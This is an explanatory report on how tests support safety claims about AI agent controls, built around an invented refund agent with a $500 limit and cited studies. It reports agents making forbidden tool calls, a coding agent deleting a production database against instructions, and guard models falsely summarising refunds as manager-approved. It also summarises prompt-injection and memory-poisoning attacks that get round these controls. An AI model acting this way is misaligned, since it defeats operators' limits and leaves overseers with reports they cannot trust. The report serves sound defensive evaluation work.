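# Synthetic, integration and live test evidence for AI safety controls

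## Safety controls, safety claims and assurance cases

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so the text it produces can trigger actions such as sending an email, changing a database or paying out money. The companies that build and run agents use safety controls to manage the risk of harm. A safety control is any measure meant to prevent, limit or detect a harmful action by an AI system, such as a written instruction to the model or a spending limit in a payment system.

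Companies usually cite tests when they claim that their controls work, but the test conditions vary widely. A developer may test the control alone on made-up inputs (synthetic evidence), run the whole system where it can't have real effects (integration evidence), or observe the deployed system with real users (live evidence). These are working labels, not established terms. How well a result supports a company's claim depends on exactly what the company claimed and how the control works.

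### A refund agent

Take an invented case. A retailer runs a customer-service agent that reads complaints, looks up orders and issues refunds. The retailer claims that no refund above $500 goes out without human approval. It could rely on any of three controls:

- (a) a sentence in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, telling it to pass larger requests to a human;
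- (b) a second language model that reads each refund the agent proposes and allows or rejects it;
- (c) a check in the payment server, a few lines of ordinary code that reject any refund above $500 unless a valid approval record exists.

The case is plausible. *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) describes a similar demonstration agent and an attack in which a customer with a damaged $149 order tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $10,000.

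A safety claim is a checkable statement that a safety property holds for a stated system under stated conditions. "Our refund agent is safe" is not checkable because nobody could say what observation would refute it. The $500 claim is easier to check, but it has gaps. If the limit applies to each payment, three payments of $400 to the same customer satisfy it. The claim also covers only payments, so an agent that promises a customer $1,200 and then cannot pay does not violate it, even though the promise causes problems for the retailer.

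### Why the claim is not about the model

The "stated system" in the refund claim has to be the configured system, meaning the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, controls and operating setting, because a model alone cannot pay anybody. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for agents, distinguishes model safety research, which studies a model as a generator of responses in a setting where it cannot alter files or change permissions, from agent safety research, which studies a model working through a particular harness in a particular environment. The harness is the software around the model that stores its memory, loads its tools and runs it step by step.

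*HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's safety depends on the harness an operator runs it in. Each of its 328 cases plants hostile content in something an agent keeps between tasks, such as its memory or a reusable skill file, and then checks whether a later, harmless request triggers it. Each configuration gets a score from 0 to 100, which is higher the earlier the attack stops. The model GPT-5.6-Sol scored 39.4 in one coding harness, Claude Code, and 62.3 in another, Codex CLI. Across different models in Claude Code, scores ranged from 22.7 to 58.7. The researchers chose the scoring weights themselves, so the exact size of these gaps is not very informative, but the harness clearly matters a good deal.

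*HarnessRisk* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness and found that the safety ranking of the models could change substantially from one harness to another. Model-only tests may therefore not show a buyer which model is safest in a given harness, though they would if a weak harness lowered every model's score by the same amount. Both works are recent preprints, and outside replication would be useful.

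The configured system also changes over time, often without an announcement. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent's behaviour can shift through its prompt templates, tools and accumulated memory while the model's version number stays the same. The model itself can also change. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications depend on a model that a supplier can update outside the owner's control. Suppose the retailer tests its refund agent in January and in March gives it a tool for issuing store credit. The model and payment server are the same, but the agent now has a second way to hand out value, which the January tests did not cover.

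### Enforced and model-dependent controls

The three refund controls differ in whether they depend on a model's behaviour. An enforced control, such as the check in the payment server, acts outside the model, so its decision does not depend on the model complying. A model-dependent control works only to the extent that a model behaves as intended. The sentence in the prompt is model-dependent, and so is the screening model, which sits outside the agent but is itself a language model that reads and assesses text.

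Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, makes nearly the same distinction, using the terms "hard" and "soft" enforcement. She calls rules that exist only as a request in a prompt "Pretty Please" enforcement. Her leading example is a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. She accepts that such requests can help a model plan well, but objects to counting them as enforcement.

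Prompts change behaviour, often by a lot. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 carried out forbidden tool calls in over 98% of threat episodes when it had not been told the policy. With the policy in its prompt, the rate fell to between 13% and 15%, which is still roughly one failure in seven. Separate guard models, which correspond to control (b), let through between about 10% and 17% of the forbidden calls, so they were not clearly better than instructing the agent. This comparison is inexact because the guards judged fixed proposals, while the instructed agent could revise its own. A guard trained for the task let through about 8%.

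A screening model's correct decision can lead it to make a wrong one later, even without an attacker. In the refund tests of *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026), a model acting as guard correctly released one item and then, in some runs, also released a restricted item that looked similar. One closing summary listed both over-limit refunds as approved by a manager, when only the earlier one was.

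*Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) calls the pattern in control (c) "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose". The model may suggest any refund, and a rule accepts the suggestion, rejects it with a reason, or restricts what the model may propose.

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attempts to extract a refund above $500 and none succeeds. If the retailer relies on the prompt, the result shows how one model responded to 1,000 particular texts, and it doesn't cover a new model version or a more inventive customer. The same limits apply if the retailer relies on the screening model, and a persuasive text might sway both models. If the retailer relies on the payment server, the wording of the attempts hardly matters, because the server doesn't process the customer's message. It matters more whether the server's code is correct, whether every payment passes through it, and whether any of the 1,000 attempts reached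 it.

A published test close to the refund example shows why that last condition matters. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) asked agents in a support role with a $500 limit for an immediate $1,200 refund. They ran six models ten times each in several set-ups and recorded whether the agent behaved properly, by paying nothing and passing the request to a human, and whether anything outside the model enforced the limit. When the refund tool was simply available, agents behaved properly in 3 of 60 trials and issued a refund in 54. When a coordinating model handed the request to specialist models with their own instructions, agents behaved properly in 57 of 60 trials, but nothing in that design would have stopped a $1,200 payment. With Skilder, their company's own product, agents behaved properly in 48 of 60 trials,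 and the limit held in all 60.

The specialists did better on behaviour, but Skilder has the better case for the claim about the limit, as its makers point out. However, its result of 60 out of 60 includes only one demand, which is an occasion on which a control has to act. In that trial, an attempt above the limit reached the check and the control blocked it. Nine of the behavioural failures were unrequested partial refunds of exactly $500, which the limit permits. A retailer that wants to prevent these refunds needs another claim and another control.

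Enforced controls can also be wrong. The demonstration code that accompanies Saboo and Dong's article blocks an update to the orders table unless the text of the command contains "149.00", the value of the order. A command that set the refund at $9,000 and mentioned 149.00 somewhere else would pass, and none of the four sample tests printed with the code would reveal the flaw. Although this code is only a demonstration, the flaw is in the rule itself, so a better model would not fix it.

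Control (c) becomes model-dependent if the payment server accepts a field reading "approved by manager" and the agent fills in that field. The code then checks only that an approval is present, leaving the model to decide whether a manager gave one. This is a practical worry because guards have treated unapproved refunds as approved. The approval record has to come from a human through a channel that the agent cannot write to.

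Model-dependent controls are still useful, because a fixed rule can check an amount against a $500 limit but cannot judge whether a customer is lying about a broken kettle. In *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) argue that fixed rules lack the awareness of context that versatile agents need, while a model's own judgement remains open to manipulation. They recommend using both, with explicit human confirmation for significant financial transactions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) leans further towards fixed rules. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, it advises concentrating on safeguards that contain no language model and that constrain what the system can do. The two positions lead to much the same approach for a limit as clear as $500, and it is hard to see a reason for leaving that limit to a prompt alone.

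### Assurance cases

A company that wants others to believe its safety claim has to give its reasons. Engineers in other industries do this with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim in a stated context. An assurance case about safety is usually called a safety case. Lee and colleagues define the three parts of an assurance case. The claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular thing. The evidence consists of artefacts, such as test results, that establish facts. The argument is the rule that connects the facts to the claim.

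*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham accident, and most recently high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire. The idea was that regulators should set goals and operators, who know their plants, should show how they meet them. The method appeals to people who work on AI partly because fixed rules would fall behind in a fast-changing industry.

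Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but concede that robust evidence of their effectiveness is lacking and that organisations tend to adopt them because they look sensible. They also acknowledge that safety cases can become a paperwork exercise. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan highlighted this danger.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, found a published AI safety case template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. They also object that developers start safety cases too late, after building the system. They argue that an aircraft is fit to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not merely because it did not crash in testing. Greenblatt, a critic they discuss, would have developers drop safety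 cases and concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks from the start.

Whatever form the argument takes, test evidence needs one to connect it to a safety claim, and more evidence of the same kind cannot replace it. Richard and colleagues explain that test evidence comes from a particular test article, under particular conditions, at sampled points and with chosen measures. It supports a claim about the system in use only to the extent that each of these matches reality. For the refund agent, a reviewer would want to know whether the tested agent had the same model version, prompt and payment code as the one customers meet, and whether the test customers argued the way real ones do. The reviewer would also want to know whether anyone tried $500.01 or a refund split into three parts, or only $1,200,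 and whether the tester checked the ledger or just read the agent's reply saying that it had refused.

Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that agents weaken the argument connecting the evidence to the claims, though the claims and the evidence may each be sound. They had military command systems in mind, but the causes they name, such as persistent memory and sources the agent chooses at run time, are just as present in a shop's help desk.

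The test by Stettler and colleagues shows how much the meaning of a result can depend on how closely the test conditions match real use. The six models were real, but the authorisation layer was a simulation of the company's product, the data behind the tools were fake, and no money could move. The researchers state this openly, but a reader who missed it might think the 60 out of 60 result came from a working payment system. Before asking how good a result is, it therefore makes sense to ask what conditions the testers obtained it in and which parts of them were real.

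## Three classes of test environment and the cases between them

A test of a safety control has five parts: the model, the control, the tools and data, the users or attackers, and the consequences. A tester can keep each part real or replace it with a stand-in. The three classes of evidence differ in which parts stay real.

Synthetic evidence comes from testing a control with constructed inputs in simulated surroundings. These surroundings are often stubs, which are small pieces of code that return a fixed answer in place of a real service. Integration evidence comes from testing the assembled system, with its real model and control, in an environment isolated from real effects. Live evidence comes from the deployed system, or an exact copy of it, working with real users, real data or real external effects.

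The table applies these definitions to the retailer's refund agent and the $500 check in its payment server.

| Part of the test | Synthetic | Integration | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Substituted: a script sends refund requests | Real: the retailer's model with its actual prompt | Real |
| Control | Real: the server's checking code | Real: the same code, connected to the agent | Real |
| Tools and data | Substituted: a stub ledger and invented orders | Mostly substituted: a sealed test ledger and invented orders | Real: the shop's own orders and ledger |
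| Users or attackers | Substituted: a list of amounts to try | Substituted: testers or scripts posing as customers | Real customers, some of them dishonest |
| Consequences | None | None outside the test ledger | Real: money leaves the retailer's account |

"Tools and data" is shorthand for the agent's environment, in which Australia's Digital Transformation Agency includes systems, data sources, infrastructure, integrations and governance constraints. Testers can easily overlook permissions, but if the test account can do more than the agent's real account, they have replaced part of the system.

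The retailer's other two controls are harder to place in the table. A tester can examine the screening model alone by giving it a list of proposed refunds. The result is synthetic evidence even though a real language model judged the refunds, because the agent, the orders and the customers were all stand-ins. The other control, the sentence in the system prompt, has an effect only when the agent's model reads it, so testing that effect requires the model.

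Sometimes the tester also replaces the control, and the result is then about the control's design. The refund trials by Stettler and colleagues, which used a simulated authorisation layer, give integration evidence about how the models behave when they have a refund tool, but no evidence about Skilder's code. One test can therefore produce different classes of evidence for different claims, depending on which parts of the test each claim relies on and whether those parts were real.

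### Test level, source, method and quality

Software engineers also sort tests by level, meaning how much of the system a test exercises. A unit test exercises one component, an integration test exercises several connected components, and an end-to-end or system test exercises the whole system. An integration test in this sense does not always produce integration evidence as this report uses the term. For example, if an engineer connects the payment server to the approval database and sends them scripted requests, the test produces synthetic evidence because no model takes part.

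Published guidance mixes the two ways of sorting. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a testing pyramid with unit, integration, end-to-end and shadow layers. The first three differ in how much of the system runs, while in the shadow layer a system runs alongside production.

*AIREP* (Abak, 2026) uses "integration exercise" in yet another way. AIREP is an experimental format for recording what a control decided, what instruction went out, what the agent did and what happened afterwards. Abak mapped the format onto the published source code of an agent called Hermes and tested the mapping with eleven scripted scenarios and made-up data. The exercise connects two pieces of software on paper, but its evidence is synthetic.

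Abak carefully draws a different distinction, between evidence from a project's own team and evidence from outsiders. An independent developer, Joel Hillier, wrote his own program for checking AIREP records and ran it on a fixed set of 18 test cases. It matched the expected answer in 17. The project's own ledger attributes the one disagreement to a mistake in the expected answer. Hillier's independence makes the result more credible, but he still worked with constructed files. The retailer's log of last month's refunds would be live evidence, even though the retailer has an incentive to present it favourably.

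The class of test environment is also separate from the kind of method used. Lee and colleagues sort the evidence in safety cases into seven categories: empirical, comparative, risk-based, expert-derived, formal methods, operational and mechanistic. Testing is one form of empirical evidence. A programmer might instead prove that the payment server's code rejects every unapproved amount above $500, or a reviewer might read the code line by line. The three classes do not apply to either activity, because neither is a test run.

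A proof still depends on assumptions about the environment. In *From Evidence to Effect*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove that a control over whether an agent may publish its work permits no unauthorised publication, provided that the control's records are trustworthy and every publication passes through it. Anyone making a similar proof for a payment server would have to establish the equivalent conditions by other means, such as checking whether payments can reach the bank without passing through the control.

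Finally, a test in a realistic environment can still be a bad test. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) judges evaluations partly by construct validity (whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure) and content validity (whether it covers all the relevant aspects). A refund test that checks only the agent's reply and not the ledger has poor construct validity, because an agent can say it refused a refund and pay it anyway. A test that tries only single payments has poor content validity if the retailer's claim also covers split ones. Even a live test can have both faults, and a careful synthetic test can avoid them.

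### Borderline cases

Agent tests often combine a real model with mock tools, which imitate real ones without doing anything outside the test. This usually gives integration evidence, as long as the control is still present. A mock refund tool barely weakens a test of the retailer's prompt instruction, which depends on whether the model tries to use the tool. The same mock can't be used to test the payment-server check, because the check runs inside the server that the mock replaces. However many conversations go well, they give no evidence about the check. The tester needs to keep the checking code and mock only what lies beyond it, such as the connection to the bank.

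Tests against a mock that always replies promptly also cannot show how an agent handles a lost reply. Real services sometimes complete an action but fail to deliver the reply, and an agent that receives no confirmation may try again and pay twice.

In *AI Sandboxes* (2026), Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo of Fujitsu Research of Europe examine a similar case using two established environments for testing agents. WebArena provides websites that the tester hosts, and ToolSandbox provides tools that remember earlier calls. They argue that a high success rate supports a claim about completing tasks with the permissions the sandbox grants, but not about operating safely on real accounts. The tests don't show that permission checks would contain an agent there, and adding more tasks of the same kind would not change this.

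How to classify replayed production traffic depends on the claim being tested. Suppose the retailer records a month of complaints and feeds them to a new version of its agent in a sealed environment. The complaints are real, but each customer's later messages were replies to the old agent and may make no sense after the new agent's response. For a claim about the agent's first response, replay through an exact copy of the production environment comes close to live evidence. For a claim about whole conversations, it is integration evidence with unusually realistic inputs. The recording also contains only the tricks that customers tried on the old agent.

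If the tester replays only the recorded refund requests, and sends them directly to the control, the evidence is synthetic. Li and colleagues ran a similar test with 32 saved model outputs. Half came from situations in which publishing was forbidden, and in six of those the model had proposed to publish anyway. The control blocked all six. The model had made a valid proposal in 12 of the 16 situations in which publishing was allowed, and the control carried out all 12. Because the outputs were fixed, the researchers could attribute the result to the control alone. However, a running agent might respond to a refusal by splitting the request or looking for another tool, which a saved output cannot do.

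In shadow mode, a system runs on real inputs as they arrive, but its outputs have no effect. For example, a human or an older agent serves the customer, and the new agent's proposed refund only goes into a log. In the most advanced stage of practice that AWS describes, organisations run shadow tests alongside production for every significant release and investigate where the results differ.

Whether a shadow run counts as live evidence depends on the claim. If the retailer claims that its agent proposes a refund above $500 in fewer than one in a thousand complaints, a shadow run provides live evidence, at least where each decision follows from a single written complaint. Longer conversations have the same problem as replay, because the customer is responding to someone other than the agent. If the retailer claims that no unapproved refund above $500 goes out, a shadow run provides no live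 evidence, because the agent can't issue refunds in shadow mode. The retailer can also run the payment check in shadow mode and record what it would have blocked. This is a good way to find legitimate refunds that the check would wrongly reject, but it doesn't test whether the check can actually stop a payment.

A canary release gives the new version to a small share of users before everyone else gets it. Every part of the test is real, so the evidence is live, though there may be very little of it. If one conversation in 10,000 includes an attempt at an unapproved refund above $500, a canary release covering 2,000 conversations has about an 82% chance of containing no attempt. In that case, no such refund would go through, but the release would not have tested the retailer's check.

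Restrictions during a trial can have the same effect. Singh and colleagues describe supervised field trials as exposing a system to real operating conditions "under restricted authority". A retailer might sensibly cap refunds at $50 during the canary release, but that cap would stop large requests before they reached the $500 check.

A staging copy is a duplicate of the deployed system on which engineers try out changes. The definition of live evidence allows for an exact copy, but a staging copy is rarely exact where it matters, even when it contains real customer data. It must not use the real payment credentials, or the test would move money, so it gives only integration evidence for the $500 claim. For a claim that the agent never reveals one customer's address to another, the data matter much more than the bank connection, and an exact copy of the part that handles customer data can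 come close to live evidence. A leak to a tester who should not see the data would also be a real harm.

Staging copies also need to be isolated from real systems. Singh and colleagues warn that a credential or a software bridge can connect a test to real systems even when the test's equipment is simulated. A test that reaches a real system by mistake has real consequences, even if it was designed as a staging test. *Agent Testing & Evaluations*, an undated community guide, groups "staging and canary" together as the times to run end-to-end tests. That works as advice on when to test the whole system, but a faulty payment check costs money in a canary release and should cost none in staging.

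### How other authors use the words

No standard or widely used document appears to define synthetic, integration and live evidence together. Each word is common, but authors give it different meanings, and "live" is the least reliable. For example, Microsoft guidance that uses a banking support agent as its example describes a tool that turns requirements into test cases and runs them "against a live agent". Here "live" means that the agent is running, whether or not the bank's customers are using it.

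The most useful example is *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), another single-author preprint. It describes software that sits between an agent and the things it can affect, and checks each operation against permissions that the model cannot change. Zhang divides the evaluation into separate groups and refuses to add them together. The last column of the table below applies the definitions used for the refund agent.

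| Zhang's group | What ran | Result | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic safety suite | The actual software, with scripted plans in place of a model | 33 of 33 tasks passed | Synthetic |
| Modelled workflows | Checks of a scenario's design, with no credit for real tool calls | 80 of 80 passed | Evidence about a design |
| Native-live workflows | Real tool calls to invented mail, customer-record and calendar services on a local machine | 3 of 3 passed | Synthetic |
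| Real-model workflows | One real model doing invented tasks in isolation | 12 of 12 runs passed | Integration |

"Native-live" means that the software made actual calls and that the tester compared the state of the service before and after each one. Zhang does not describe a language model choosing those calls, and says that success with local services does not show that the system would work with commercial ones. The counts should be kept separate because a combined result of 83 out of 83 workflows passed would be correct but misleading, since 80 of them involved no real tool call.

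The real-model runs include a task much like the retailer's. The agent works through a real web browser in an isolated customer portal. It has to ignore an instruction planted in a customer's text, take account of a new constraint after a restart, issue exactly one partial refund and then read the order back. It succeeded in all three runs. Zhang calls this part of the evaluation a "live gate", although no real customer or money was involved. The scoring separates the control from the model, so a run counts as safe if the agent attempts a forbidden call and the software refuses it, even though the model may have failed to follow its instructions. Zhang presents the results as a description of one model configuration, not as general success rates.

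Li and colleagues distinguish "deterministic" from "live" tests on a different basis. Their deterministic study uses 960 cases, built from six recorded executions, to compare complete controls with versions that lack one function. When they removed the rule that each approval works only once, reused approvals led to 12 unsafe effects.

In each of the live study's 24 runs, the researchers changed a permission while a real call was in progress and then tried to publish the result. The control blocked publication in all 12 runs where the change was relevant and allowed it in all 12 where it was not. This kind of test can catch a fault that a recording might miss, such as a refund going through after a manager has withdrawn approval. But Li and colleagues say their runtime studies used fixed contents and no paid model calls. "Live" therefore refers to the timing, and the results are closer to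 synthetic evidence than to evidence from a system in use.

"Sandbox" is even broader. Singh and colleagues distinguish five overlapping kinds:

- simulations;
- digital twins, which are models linked to a physical asset by data from it;
- security ranges, where testers stage attacks;
- regulatory sandboxes, which are trials under official supervision;
- environments in which software agents use tools.

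"Sandbox" can mean a regulatory sandbox, which can include real consumers, or a simulation, where the program under test may be the only real component. Readers therefore can't tell which class of evidence a company has if it says only that it tested its agent "in a sandbox".

To make a sandbox result interpretable, Singh and colleagues describe the test by eight items: the system, the model of its environment, the boundary, the inputs a tester can vary, the measurements, the ways to intervene, the preserved records and the remaining risk. In a refund test, the boundary might be a network rule that stops payment requests from reaching the bank, and the remaining risk would include anything the tester left out, such as refunds in another currency. They propose that a test should support a claim about deployment only as far as its weakest necessary part allows.

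Singh and colleagues also arrange tests in stages, starting with an offline benchmark, followed by simulation, deployed software in a simulated environment, real hardware, a supervised field trial and finally continuous monitoring. The middle stages resemble integration evidence and the last two are live. They don't think later stages replace earlier ones. If two software processes interfere with each other and nobody logs it, a field trial cannot recover the fault afterwards, and a simulation that runs perfectly every time cannot show how fast a physical relay responds.

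### The three levels of NIST's ARIA programme

The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has three testing levels, which seem to match synthetic, integration and live evidence. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) sets different questions for each level. Model testing checks whether an application and its safeguards perform as claimed. Red teaming measures how many violations people can provoke and identifies the conditions under which the safeguards fail. Field testing examines how often people in regular use meet information that affects them for better or worse, and what they intend to do about it.

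The programme substitutes harmless content for dangerous content. In one scenario, an application has to discuss a television series without revealing the plot beyond a certain episode, which stands in for guarding information on subjects such as dangerous biological materials. The other scenarios involve meal and travel planning. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues.

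The glossary of NIST's pilot report (2025) defines field testing as people interacting with applications "in realistic settings". Testers read instructions such as "Suppose you want to plan some upcoming travel", chatted with the application and filled in a questionnaire that asked how likely they were to take the trip. The testers were real people, but NIST had set most of their tasks, and the outcome measured was a stated intention. Schwartz and colleagues call these "quasi-real world conditions", which is a fair description.

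By the real-or-substituted test, this is integration evidence. So are the results of the other two levels, because even model testing sent its prompts to the complete application. The levels differ mainly in who supplies the inputs and why, and NIST says in its design document that each uses a different testing approach. They are still useful categories, but they don't determine the test environment. A retailer could apply all three to its refund agent inside one sealed environment, or red-team the deployed system.

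The pilot's example scores are another reason not to treat the levels as a ranked sequence. A higher score means more risk, and the maximum is 10.

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, since each had a different task. The level with the highest score differs from row to row. The meal planner looked worst under the scripted prompts, but there were only eight of them, and one asked for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better". Its score may reflect the prompts as much as the application. The judging was also uncertain. In the uncalibrated annotations, 111 of 741 answers on whether an application had violated its guardrail were "unable to determine".

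## Synthetic evidence and what it can bound

NIST's annotators sometimes couldn't tell whether an application had broken its rules. A synthetic test mostly avoids this problem because the tester writes down the right answer to each case before running it. The check in the retailer's payment server suits this kind of test well because it takes a few definite inputs, such as an amount and an approval record, and either pays the refund or refuses it.

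### Building a test of the payment check

The tester should take the right answers from the retailer's claim, not from the code. If a programmer reads the code, sees that it pays refunds of exactly $500 and records "pay" as the right answer, the code passes that test by definition. Under the retailer's claim, no refund above $500 is allowed without approval, so the server may pay $500.00 but must refuse an unapproved refund of $500.01.

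The tester then replaces everything around the check. A stub ledger records payments, a stub bank accepts them, and a stub approval service gives whatever reply the case needs. A small set of cases might look like this:

| Refund request | Reply from the approval service | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| $499.99 or $500.00 | No approval on record | Pay |
| $500.01 | No approval on record | Refuse |
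| $1,200 | Valid approval for this order and amount | Pay |
| $1,200 | Approval for a different order | Refuse |
| $1,200, sent twice | One valid approval | Pay once |
| $400, three times on one order | No approval on record | Depends on the claim |
| $1,200 | No reply, because the service is down | Do not pay |

The tester can't fill in the answer for the split refund until the retailer decides whether its limit applies to each payment or to the whole order.

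The last row is an example of fault injection, in which the tester deliberately breaks something the control relies on. This test matters because a programmer may have let refunds through during an outage to avoid annoying customers. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for connecting test results to deployment decisions, and recommends testing controls during partial outages, under heavy load and while the monitoring is failing. It is a single-author preprint, and Srivastava states that the method has not yet been empirically validated.

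The "pay" rows are needed too, since a check that refused every refund would pass all the others. After each case, the tester should inspect both the stub ledger and the server's reply. It also helps to run the whole set against a deliberately broken check, such as one that never looks up the approval. If every case still passes, then passing them is only weak evidence that the real check works.

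When the inputs, stubs and clock are fixed, the tester can repeat the run exactly. The retailer can rerun the set after every code change, and a different result probably comes from that change. Rerunning the set on unchanged code adds almost no evidence.

### What a pass establishes

If every case passes, the retailer knows that this version of the check gives the right answer on those cases. The cases can include combinations that live use might not produce for years, such as an over-limit request during an approval outage, and others that would be reckless to stage with real money.

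The tester calls the check directly, so a pass does not show that every payment goes through it. The store-credit tool that the retailer added in March would bypass the check, and every case in the table would still pass. A pass also does not show that real requests resemble the test cases.

Synthetic tests establish less about the screening model. A tester can give it the same list of proposed refunds, but in use it may also see persuasive messages from customers and its own earlier decisions. The guard model that wrongly released a restricted item after correctly releasing a similar one might have passed a test of each item alone. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Because a language model can give different answers to the same input, running each case only once provides weak evidence.

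### The zero-failure bound

Many safety claims concern how often a control fails, but a list of passed trials does not by itself give that rate. Suppose a control fails on an unknown share p of the demands placed on it. If trials are independent, it passes n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were 0.10, the chance of 29 passes in a row would be about 4.7%, so such a run would be surprising.

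To turn this into a limit, the tester chooses a confidence level c and finds the failure rate at which a clean run would have a probability of only 1 − c:

(1 − p)^n = 1 − c

Solving for p gives the upper limit on the failure rate:

p = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

At 95% confidence, the formula gives these limits:

| Independent trials, no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 29 | 0.10 |
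| 299 | 0.01 |
| 2,995 | 0.001 |

For small rates, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of trials, which statisticians call the rule of three. A limit ten times lower therefore takes about ten times as many trials.

The 95% confidence level describes the test method. If the true failure rate were above the limit, fewer than 5% of such runs would have no failures. It is not the probability that this particular control is within the limit, which also depends on how likely it was, before the test, that the control was bad. The limit is an upper bound, not an estimate of the failure rate, so a control with no failures in 29 trials may fail on one demand in ten or on none at all.

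Srivastava applies the bound to an invented refund agent much like the retailer's. Its owners decide before testing that they can accept a failure rate of at most 0.10 for a limited pilot. The tester forces over-limit refund calls through a test gateway, which leaves aside whether the model would have made them. None of the 25 forced refunds goes through, but the upper limit is 0.137, so this perfect score doesn't support the claim. The team then adds an independent check on the server, and a reviewer from outside the team forces 60 more refunds. Again none goes through, and the limit falls to 0.060. That is enough for the pilot, though Srivastava says a general release would need a far lower threshold. (These limits are slightly higher than the formula above gives because Srivastava uses a two-sided interval.)

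*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) considers what to do when software fails during a test run. It starts from the common requirement that developers of safety-critical software remove every known fault. Because the repaired program is no longer the one that passed the earlier trials, the simplest cautious policy is to start counting trials again from zero.

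Restarting the test after each repair can eventually produce a run with no failures by chance. Suppose the true failure rate is 1% and the repairs don't improve it. Each run of 299 trials then has about a 5% chance of showing no failures, but the chance that at least one of ten runs shows none is about 40%. A retailer that reports only its final clean run has overstated its evidence, and a reviewer should ask how many runs came before it.

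### Where the cases come from

The bound holds only for the distribution of cases that the tester sampled. A fixed piece of code, given the same request in the same circumstances, either always fails or never fails, so its failure rate depends on how often customers send the requests that make it fail. Littlewood and Wright describe operational testing as generating test cases with the same statistical properties as real use, and the bound applies to real use only if the sample is of this kind.

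The hand-written cases for the payment check are not a random sample. The tester chose $500.01 because programmers often get boundaries wrong, not because customers often ask for that amount. Such cases are good at finding faults, but the tester can't put their number into the formula. Random sampling might never produce $500.01, so a careful retailer would do both and report the results separately.

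The mix of cases can also change after the test. Suppose 299 of the retailer's 2,995 clean trials were split refunds and the rest were single large ones. The limit for the whole mix is 0.001, but the limit for split refunds alone is 0.01. If dishonest customers learn to split their requests, the retailer can rely only on the 0.01 limit. If the tester tried no split refunds, the trials set no limit on that kind of failure. Attackers are likely to use methods that the test covered little or not at all, because they choose their methods partly in response to the controls they meet. Srivastava therefore limits results on misuse to the version tested and the amount of attacking effort used.

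The other assumption is that the tests are independent, and testers can break it without noticing. Suppose a script generates 3,000 unapproved requests, one for each whole-dollar amount from $501 to $3,500. The check compares every amount with 500 and takes the same path through the code each time. If it refuses one request, it will almost certainly refuse the rest, so 3,000 passes provide little more evidence than one.

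Language-model tests have a milder version of this problem, because testers often write prompts by varying a few templates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction from survey statistics:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the average number of cases in a family, and ρ is the correlation within a family, which is 0 if the cases are unrelated and 1 if they all pass or fail together. For example, 3,000 clean cases from 120 templates, with 25 cases each, count as 3,000 trials if ρ is 0, and the limit is 0.1%. If ρ is 0.1, they count as about 880 trials and the limit is roughly 0.34%. If ρ is 1, they count as 120 and the limit is about 2.5%. Kaur warns that putting the effective number into the formula gives only an approximation, but it is clear that correlation raises the limit.

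What the tester counts as one trial also matters. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, where 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. At 95% confidence, the rate per prompt is between 0.33% and 3.09%. However, Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful, so the rate per response, which matters most to users, is missing.

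The same care applies to human attackers. If an expert sends a hundred messages, basing each one on the reply to the last, Kaur counts one trial. A second trial would need a different attacker who starts with nothing carried over from the first.

### Suites built on mocks

Developers often publish large counts of passing tests in which mocks replace the model or the outside services. *AgentTrustCI* (Gupta, 2026) describes a framework that uses records of a Java agent's actions to check whether the agent used permitted tools, whether tool results support its answer and whether it took the required steps in order. The suite has 55 invented cases, 30 of them with a deliberate fault. In one, a customer asks to search support tickets and the agent closes a ticket instead. The framework caught all 30 faults and accepted all 25 faultless records.

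The tests used a mock agent that returned the stored record for each case, not a language model, so the result applies only to the checking code. Gupta explains that the lack of false alarms on 25 faultless records doesn't estimate the framework's false alarm rate in production. Each of the three checks caught only ten faults on its own because Gupta designed every fault to be visible to exactly one check.

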